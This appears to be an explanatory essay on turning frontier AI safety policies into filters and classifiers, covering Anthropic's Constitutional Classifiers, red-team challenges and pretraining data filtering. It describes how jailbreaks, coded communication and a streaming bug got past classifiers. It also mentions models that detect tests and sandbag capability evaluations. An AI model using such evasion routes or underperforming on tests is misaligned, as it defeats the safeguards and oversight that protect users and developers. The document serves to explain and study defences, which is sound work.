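# Technical enforcement of frontier AI safety policies: filters, classifiers and their weaknesses

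## How a written safety policy becomes a working filter

Many companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, publish a frontier safety policy describing what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability, such as enough command of biology to help a novice make a weapon. The developer promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. A safeguard is any technical control meant to prevent harmful use or harmful behaviour of the model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests, using a separate program to screen what users type and what the model answers, and restricting who may open an account.

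Frontier AI safety policies are new. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of these policies are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. The policies already have practical effects. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

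A written safety policy cannot block misuse by itself. Company staff have to turn it into software that determines, while the user waits, whether to send the answer to each request.

### One promise, followed through

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The less demanding one covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this threshold through its own risk assessment. It does not name the deciding tests in advance because, it says, AI is developing too fast for highly specific detail.

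For models past that threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a grading scheme from earlier versions). For filters, it promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". A classifier is a trained model that scores text as allowed or prohibited, and the Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trained on examples generated from a written list of rules. Anthropic therefore uses an existing product as the minimum and gives no failure rate alongside it. To check the promise, an outsider would need to know how robust the initial version was, and by what test.

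Staff then draw up the list of prohibited content. The policy may refer to "weapons with catastrophic potential", but users ask about cell cultures, protein structures and the rules for shipping laboratory samples, so staff have to decide which of these topics the model may discuss. Much of this material is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of pathogen research, which supports vaccine development but could also help someone modify a dangerous organism. The Forum advises developers to define the harmless categories as explicitly as the harmful ones, because the classifier is then more likely to learn the boundary between them. A chemist who wants to know whether Claude will answer a question would learn more from this list than from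 the policy.

Engineers train the classifier on examples from the list. The classifier returns a score, such as the probability that a text breaks the rules, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the text is flagged. A low cut-off stops more harmful text but also more harmless text. The Frontier Model Forum says developers choose the cut-off based on their tolerance for risk and the setting in which people use the model. Two companies with the same policy, list and classifier could therefore run filters of very different strictness if they chose different cut-offs.

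Finally, the flag has to trigger an action. The system can block or alter the answer, end the session, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. The company can also ban the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. A milder option is fallback, in which a less capable model answers the blocked request.

Work on a filter continues after it goes live, so the filter can change from week to week while the policy's wording stays the same. In an October 2024 plan that it marked as non-binding, Anthropic said its staff would respond to a new jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, by retraining the classifiers and testing them against the new pattern. If no patch was ready, they would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

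### How much of this the policies settle

The corresponding document at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), whose second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate text on how its practices align with new legal requirements. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

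| Step | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Finding that a model has reached it | Company's own risk assessment; no tests named in advance | Automated tests with preset indicative scores, then the judgement of an internal advisory group |
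| Required safeguard | Classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, plus access controls, red-teaming and security | Safeguards of a "High standard" before external release; a menu of examples, none compulsory |
| List of prohibited content | Staff decide | Staff decide |
| Measure of success | No figure | Staff choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard; no figures in the framework |
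| Cut-off score | No figure | No figure |
| Action after a flag | Staff decide | Examples only: blocking, human review, bans |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it |

OpenAI goes further than Anthropic in measuring success. Its staff must decide how to test each safeguard and what result counts as good enough. A Safeguards Report then gives the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, the evidence on efficacy and an estimate of the remaining risk. Possible measures include the resources a red team (people with permission to attack the safeguard) needs for each success, the time staff take to patch a new jailbreak, and the number of accounts testers can open without detection. OpenAI also dropped its earlier method of re-running the dangerous-capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched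 on. It now calls that method flawed, presumably because a model can refuse a fixed set of test questions and still answer someone who keeps rephrasing them.

All this evidence has to show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently", so a reader with only the public text could not tell whether a filter had passed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right about the substance but a little harsh about the procedure, since OpenAI does commit to writing the reports, having the advisory group review them, and publishing information, redacted if necessary, about the safeguards on any model beyond the High threshold.

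The people who decide whether to ship the product also want to ship it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group and may act without its participation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that the company adds little to dangers other developers already create.

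Anthropic has loosened the wording of its policy because of competition. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model beyond the threshold only once it had the ASL-3 safeguards in place and had checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), the policy has separated the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The promise about classifiers is one of the company's own plans, so it remains in force. The recommendations call for a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get round the safeguards. Anthropic expects to make that case but does not guarantee it against "continually adaptive attackers".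 Its only commitment here is to hold back a highly capable model that lacks such a case while the company has a clear lead over its competitors.

OpenAI also has an adjustment clause. If it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. Both companies' argument is hard to dismiss, since a filter on one model does little against an attacker who can use another. The drawback is that the strength of the promised filter now depends in part on what rivals do.

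A developer can also set a capability threshold before it defines the safeguard standard for that threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from 2025, has a Critical level above High. If a model reaches Critical cyber capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework does not define that standard. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it set out the safeguards it considered necessary. An outsider could not have derived those requirements in advance from version 2.

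### Where each safeguard sits

A filter is one of several controls, which act on different material at different times. Before release, developers can remove dangerous documents from the training data or try to make a trained model unlearn dangerous information. The Frontier Model Forum considers the effect uncertain, partly because a model may reconstruct removed facts from related ones. Refusal training also happens before release and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It is fragile because further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo it, and jailbreaks can bypass it. If developers overcorrect, the model starts refusing ordinary medical questions.

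Access control applies when a person signs up or logs in. Most customers get the standard safeguards. Under trusted access, users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get looser safeguards, and Anthropic's current policy allows exemptions from its classifiers for such users. Anthropic's 2024 plan set two criteria for partners, general trustworthiness and a beneficial use, and treated this vetting as making up for the relaxed filter. OpenAI's examples of access control include identity checks that keep banned users from returning under new names.

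An input filter scores the user's prompt, and an output filter scores the model's answer. Anthropic planned for the output filter to update its score with each token (roughly a word or part of one), which keeps the delay short and allows the system to stop an answer partway through. For either filter, engineers can prompt an ordinary language model to classify text as harmful or not, which is easy to set up but takes a lot of computing power at scale. A custom-trained classifier takes longer to develop but tends to cost less per exchange. Pattern matching on fixed words or code is fast and perfectly consistent but misses context.

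A linear probe is a classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. It takes very little compute to run. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a probe can sometimes detect a problem when both the prompt and the answer look innocent. However, engineers generally have to retrain it for every new version of the model, and it may do worse on the varied material of real use than on its training examples.

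Offline monitoring runs after the answer has gone out. Because no user is waiting, the developer can run more intensive analysis. For example, Anthropic sketched a flowchart in which a small model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Stored logs also let staff look for patterns across a user's history, which matters because an attacker can split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless. The drawback is that the company keeps and reads what people wrote. Human reviewers come last and handle cases where the automated score is unclear. They judge ambiguous material better than software does, at least for now, but they are slow.

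According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Some of these controls are internal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated test environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring while employees use a model, and protection against misuse once customers have it.

How the layers combine matters more than their number. OpenAI organises its safeguards against malicious users under three claims: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not misuse it. For every plausible known route to severe harm, at least one of these claims must hold. A developer may therefore tolerate a filter that lets some harmful requests through if monitoring is fast enough to catch the people who make them.

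Adding a second filter helps less when it misses the same harmful exchanges as the first. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful exchanges and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.25%. But if engineers trained both from the same list and that list has a gap, both filters have the same gap, and the second adds no protection there. This is a good reason to test safeguards in combination as well as individually, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

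### Counting the mistakes

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks harmless content and a false negative when it lets harmful content through. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. Changing the cut-off usually improves one and worsens the other.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the harmful material is. Suppose that users have 1,000,000 exchanges with a model and 10 of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. (The numbers are invented, but a filter this accurate would be a good one.) It then flags 9 or 10 harmful exchanges, and with them 0.05% of 999,990, which is about 500 harmless ones. Write $p$ for the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the rate of false flags among harmless exchanges:

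$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 500} \approx 2\%$$

Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would still be about 2% if the filter caught all 10. For half of the flags to be correct at the original recall, engineers would have to cut false flags more than fiftyfold, to about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges.

Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag blocks one answer, then one exchange in 2,000 ends in an unwarranted refusal, and a company might well accept that for protection against a catastrophe. Virologists and security researchers will get these refusals far more often than people asking for recipes. If a human reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the 510 flags take about 42 hours to review, and nearly all of the exchanges will be innocent. If the company bans an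 account on every flag, 98 out of 100 bans will be wrong.

A second check is useful in practice because it can remove most of the false positives. If a stronger model re-examines the 510 flagged exchanges and keeps 95% of the harmful ones but only 1% of the harmless ones, about 9 harmful and 5 harmless exchanges remain. Precision rises to roughly 64%, while recall over the two stages falls to 90%. This calculation assumes that the stronger model does not misclassify the same harmless texts as the weaker one, though in dual-use science it often might.

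Decisions to ban users should also depend on the number of flags over time. At the same rate of false flags, a harmless user with 200 exchanges a month has almost a 10% chance of at least one. Requiring three flags in a month before a ban lowers the chance of a wrongful ban to about 1 in 6,500, if false flags occur at random. A toxicologist's false flags are not random, because her ordinary work keeps producing the same kind of question. A rule that looks safe on average could therefore lock her out within days. Trusted access exists largely for users whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers the filter.

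Even if a filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges, a person who makes 14 independent attempts has about an even chance of getting at least one through. That person will also have triggered about 13 flags. A filter that only blocks discards the information in those flags, which is why developers connect it to account monitoring.

These calculations all assume a known recall, but nobody knows a filter's recall in live use. False positives tend to annoy customers, while false negatives go unnoticed unless someone finds them later. Developers therefore estimate recall by staging attacks themselves or paying others to do so, and the attackers' skill limits how accurate the estimate can be.

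Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may therefore entrench measures that do not work or wait until it is too late. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says the world's risk management frameworks are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

The same authors also report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This has an indirect but serious effect on filters. If a model underperforms in its capability tests, it may never officially reach the threshold at which the policy requires a stronger filter. OpenAI anticipated this problem, which it calls sandbagging, and proposes either finding a test method that overcomes it or assuming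 a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

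## Keyword and pattern filters

The simplest program that can carry out a safety policy is a keyword filter, which flags text containing listed words or patterns. It first normalises the text, for instance by converting capitals to lower case and reducing accented or look-alike characters to one form, so that "Anthrax" and "ANTHRAX" match the same entry. It then searches the text using exact or pattern rules. An exact rule finds a fixed string and has to match whole words only, because "pricing" contains "ricin", the name of a poison. A pattern rule finds a family of strings, such as every word beginning with "vaccin", or two terms within ten words of each other.

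One hit is weak evidence, so engineers may require two or more before the filter flags a text. Long documents reach a fixed minimum more easily than short ones, which is a reason to measure density instead, for example in hits per thousand words. Engineers can also add an allowlist of phrases that cancel a hit, such as "anthrax vaccine".

A keyword or pattern filter runs on an ordinary processor at very little cost and always gives the same result for the same text. When a user complains about a block, staff can find the entry that caused it and correct it, whereas a trained classifier usually gives a score without a readable reason.

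Keyword filters make mistakes because words are a poor guide to meaning. Suppose a farmer writes that anthrax has killed two of her neighbour's cows and asks when to vaccinate her own herd. A filter that looks for "anthrax" will flag this routine veterinary question. If she asks instead about "the disease that kills cattle overnight and survives for decades in the soil", the filter will miss the reference to anthrax. Someone with a prohibited question could avoid the listed words in the same way.

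Adjusting the rules to reduce one of these failures tends to increase the other. If the filter blocks only text with at least two matches, the farmer's first question gets through, but so does any other short question with a single listed word. An allowlist entry for "anthrax vaccine" also exempts a harmful text that mentions the vaccine.

In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that the ride-hailing company Uber runs around customer-facing AI agents. They say that fixed rules often miss new attacks. They also considered letting through only approved kinds of request, but that design often blocks too many legitimate users, because nobody can list everything a customer might reasonably ask. Uber's lists therefore contain descriptions of meaning, which software has to interpret, rather than words to match.

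### A classifier behind the list

A word list is more useful as the first stage of a cascade, in which a cheap filter screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. Take 10,000 documents, of which 100 are targets, and a list that flags 90 of the targets and 900 other documents. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is 90/990, or about 9%. A classifier then reads the 990 flagged documents and keeps the flag on 95% of the true hits and 2% of the false ones, which leaves 85.5 targets and 18 others on average:

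$$\text{precision} = \frac{85.5}{85.5 + 18} \approx 83\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{85.5}{100} \approx 86\%$$

The saving comes from running the classifier on only a tenth of the documents. However good the classifier is, it cannot recover the 10 targets that the list missed. The list therefore needs high recall but can have poor precision, whereas a list that blocked users directly would need both to be high.

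### Removing dangerous text before training

The fullest public measurement of this arrangement covers training data rather than users' questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never reads certain biology stays ignorant of it. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The accompanying blog post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, argues that refusal training and input filters are plausibly effective only when users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors.

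The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, targeted "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological threats. They had a language model extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers on such subjects and confirm that each term was relevant. They then compared these papers with papers on general biology, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the proxy papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

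Any document with two or more listed terms went to the second stage. That was about 35 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training phase (8.42%), and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. A small classifier then scored these documents in chunks, and any document with a chunk scoring above 0.0105 was removed. This very low cut-off removed 4.96% of the final-phase documents, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation used for training, and about half of that went into generating examples for the classifier.

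On labelled test documents, the word list alone had a recall of about 98%. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% once the test included web pages. Both recall and precision would probably be lower on ordinary web text. Precision would fall because more than a third of the test documents were targets, and ordinary web text contains far fewer. The web pages in the test came from text that the list had already flagged, so they could not show which targets it missed. The 98% recall therefore applies only to material much like the papers that supplied the terms. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

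The researchers looked at samples of what the filter removed. Even with the classifier in place, the filter discarded a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. They concede that the false-positive rate is probably high. Trained classifiers on live traffic can make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that its nuclear-weapons classifier flagged harmless conversations about current events. A second system cleared them after reviewing several flagged conversations together.

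To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models' sensitive knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Guessing scores 25% on this test, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, where guessing still scores 25%, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

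| Filter on the training data | Sensitive biology, multiple choice | Sensitive biology, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list alone, then list and classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

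The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version. They kept half or more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice version, though some of that may be test-taking skill. Filtering did little or no damage to general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows are weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because nearly all of the gain comes from one reading test. The unfiltered model's score on that test is 47% in one of the paper's tables and 52% in another.

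The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. After about 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the sensitive papers, the models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, consistently failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

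O'Brien and colleagues published the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They caution that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think suitable text may be the scarcer resource, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They also call their attacks a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Casper made a broader claim than the experiments support in a University of Oxford press statement (2025), saying the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

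When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models could still answer questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt. This weakness may matter less than it first appears, because a person who can find the right passage needs the model less. It could even be useful for a model behind a developer's own interface, because the developer could give only vetted users a database of the missing material.

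Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for shaping behaviour. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity, unlike virology, does not depend on precise knowledge from a small set of documents.

Their models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public test, and none of the models had chat training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that filtering works better on larger models. It removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and uses medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model had a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning it learned the subject roughly as if its developers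 had used a 7,000th of the computing power. The trend is encouraging, but 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that needed the least compute measured the density of listed names. Adding it to a trained classifier, so that either could flag a document, brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same text. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the word list reduced the amount of text the classifier had to process, which seems to be the better reason to keep a list once a good classifier exists.

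The classifier that Chen and colleagues chose lowered the score on dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the 8.7 points above guessing. Their tests also show that a filter's accuracy on prepared examples can be a poor predictor of its effect. A large model prompted with written rules ranked first on synthetic documents, but when the researchers added it to the pipeline as a second step, the trained model's dangerous knowledge rose slightly.

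### Word lists in public services

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a word list used in a live chat service. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's query with a list of terms common in "ethical and safety scenarios". If it finds a match, another model, DeepSeek-V3, reviews the query and answer against written standards, and the system uses that review to decide whether to retract the exchange. The standards cover weapons and hacking, but also profanity, investment advice and compliance with local policies, so the filter covers much more than catastrophic risk.

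DeepSeek tested the system on its own set of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English. Unsafe answers fell from 25.2% to 8.5% and safe, relevant answers fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, while rejections rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. On balance, about three-quarters of the extra rejections replaced unsafe answers and a quarter replaced safe ones. All of the questions were about sensitive subjects, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary use. The first stage checks only the query, so if a harmful request contains no listed term, DeepSeek-V3 never reviews the answer.

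The company published the review standards but not the list. Withholding the list is reasonable because publishing it would show attackers which words to avoid, but outsiders then cannot check its coverage. Anthropic commits to classifiers in its policy and OpenAI leaves the choice of safeguard open in its framework, so neither document shows whether a word list runs in front of the trained filters. Disclosure about training data was no better when O'Brien and colleagues surveyed it. Several frontier developers had said that they filter harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it, or how they judged success. Chen and colleagues have since described a method in some detail, but as an experiment, and they named no released Claude model that went through it.

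### Counting refusals by stock phrases

Researchers can also use word lists to grade a model's answers. To measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, a script can search its answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help with that" and count every answer without one as a failure of the safeguard. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it has the same two weaknesses as a keyword filter. The script counts an answer that apologizes and then gives the harmful details as a refusal, and it counts nonsense or a refusal in unusual words as compliance.

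Even a script that recognised every refusal would misjudge models, because a model can respond safely without refusing. In DeepSeek's test, graders built on versions of GPT-4o sorted responses into unsafe answers, rejections, and relevant answers with suitable cautions. OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 3.6%, but their rates of unsafe answers were close, at 9.0% for o1 and 10.7% for Claude. A script that counted every response other than a refusal as harmful would have given Claude a failure rate of 96.4%, about nine times the measured rate.

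Grading answers by their meaning avoids much of this, but the grader needs checking too. DeepSeek reports over 95% agreement between its graders and people on a sample of the answers. On HarmBench, a public safety test, it replaced a smaller grading model with GPT-4o after finding the smaller model's results unreliable. Scoring rules also affect the results. DeepSeek counted automatic rejections as safe, and R1's HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 89.3% with the filter switched on. The company attributes R1's weak performance on that test to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, so the 54-point rise is poor evidence that the filter protects against weapons or cyberattacks.

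## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers: training a filter from written rules

Unlike a word list, a trained classifier needs many labelled examples, including disguised requests that no user has sent yet. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write these examples from a list of rules. The team, most of it at Anthropic, mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which it defined as prompting methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. A novice trying to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, so on this view a jailbreak that works on one question in ten does far less harm than one that works on nearly all.

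### From rules to a filter

The list of rules, or constitution, describes both prohibited and allowed content. The paper prints one for chemical weapons. Its prohibited part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any Schedule 1 chemical (the most tightly controlled class in the Chemical Weapons Convention), as well as evading export controls and suppliers' checks. The allowed part is much longer. It includes cooking chemistry, batteries, school laboratory work and everyday subjects such as diet charts. It also includes counterfeiting, phishing and other crimes unrelated to chemistry, which this filter is meant to leave to the model's own refusal training.

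A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to assist with anything, writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model discards accidental refusals. Software produces more examples by translating the originals, rephrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combining these methods. For their prototype, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks. They left this material out of the later chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples in it were too close to the prohibited categories and made the training data noisier. They also added harmless queries collected from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

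Engineers then fine-tune two language models on the examples. Models without any chat or safety training work best as a starting point, because earlier training can teach a model, for instance, to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, which conflicts with the narrower rules.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt inside a template that describes the task, and predicts the next word of a verdict. The output classifier reads only the answer, and gives a new score after every token. Take an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful. After the first $T'$ tokens, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training penalises its errors at every position:

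$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ (binary cross-entropy) grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token. Its weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly training preserves the classifier's original language skill.

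In live use, the system stops the answer at the first token whose score exceeds the cut-off. It cannot take that decision back, so the highest score so far is the one that counts. Training on the highest score from the start is unstable, because only one token in each answer then receives a correction. The researchers therefore began with the individual scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum:

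$$p = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z$ is the classifier's raw output at a token, $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Both classifiers were more accurate when they predicted a verdict in words than when they scored each token. The researchers still used token-by-token scoring for the output classifier because it makes streaming simple. In a test of 10,000 attacks, 117 answers (1.17%) had already revealed harmful content by the time the output classifier stopped them.

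A classifier that checks only the answer can miss a harmful one whose meaning depends on the question, such as an answer in a code the user has just taught the model. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. The gap evidently remained a problem, since the redesigned system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* evaluates each answer in its conversational context.

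The researchers set the cut-offs by trying many pairs of values for the two classifiers and choosing the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations and could not exceed 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, a test made of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals could rise by up to 5 percentage points.

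### Editing the rules

The constitution is used in training but not when the system runs. If staff want to allow, say, questions about the history of chemical disarmament, they add a line to the allowed part, generate requests and answers on that subject, retrain both classifiers and set the cut-offs again. Only testing can show whether the filter behaves as the developers intended when they wrote the rules.

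When Sharma and colleagues removed all the training data that came from the allowed part but kept the contractors' harmless text, the filter caught far fewer attacks. According to the paper, including the data from the allowed part improves robustness by over 40%. The likely reason is the limit on false positives. A classifier trained on little harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so engineers have to raise the cut-off to stay within the limit, and more attacks then score below it. Removing only the ordinary chemistry, only the unrelated crimes or only the everyday subjects also made the filter worse, especially the output classifier.

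In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives by finding the topics that one version wrongly blocked, adding them to the allowed part and retraining. Broader prohibitions probably also block more innocent conversations. With the improved training method, a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of real traffic, while the chemical-weapons filter added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The two figures may not be strictly comparable.

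### Red-teaming and automated tests

Anthropic ran two large tests with human attackers. In both, a grading model compared each answer with the details that a helpful-only model usually gives when asked the same question.

| | Prototype, invited testers | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two months | February 3 to 10, 2025 |
| Questions | 10 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8 on chemical weapons |
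| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Best result | No report answered all ten questions | Four participants answered all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Rewards | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. This first test therefore shows only that a very strict filter can resist skilled attackers for a long time.

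An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the average score of a helpful-only answer. Of 113 reports, nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. However, participants had little reason to aim for full detail, because Anthropic paid them as soon as they reached half. Sharma and colleagues argue that the best attackers mostly exploited the grading, for example by obtaining very long answers that scored points through volume. That is plausible, but it also makes the scores a rough measure of safety, and the researchers acknowledge that the grading could err in both directions.

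One report looked like a universal jailbreak because a bug in the surrounding software released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair for a research result, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the bug.

After this test the team rebuilt the filter with a longer section on allowed content in its rules, more training data and a smaller underlying model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. For an automated test, they generated 10,000 attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons, including 5,681 that used disguises absent from the training data. They kept only attacks that a helpful-only model answered harmfully. Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that these attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the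 classifiers added. No single disguise worked on all ten questions. The reduction is large, but a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a refusal as a person would. The cut-offs were also apparently tuned on the same collection of attacks, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for chemistry. In 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test written for graduate-level scientists, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broader and easier exam. Larger classifiers blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so part of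 the problem seems to be that a small model does not understand difficult chemistry.

The 23.7% added computing cost is an estimate based on Anthropic's published prices. An average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens. The calculation assumes that the output classifier processes each finished answer once, although the live version scores the answer as it streams.

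### The public challenge

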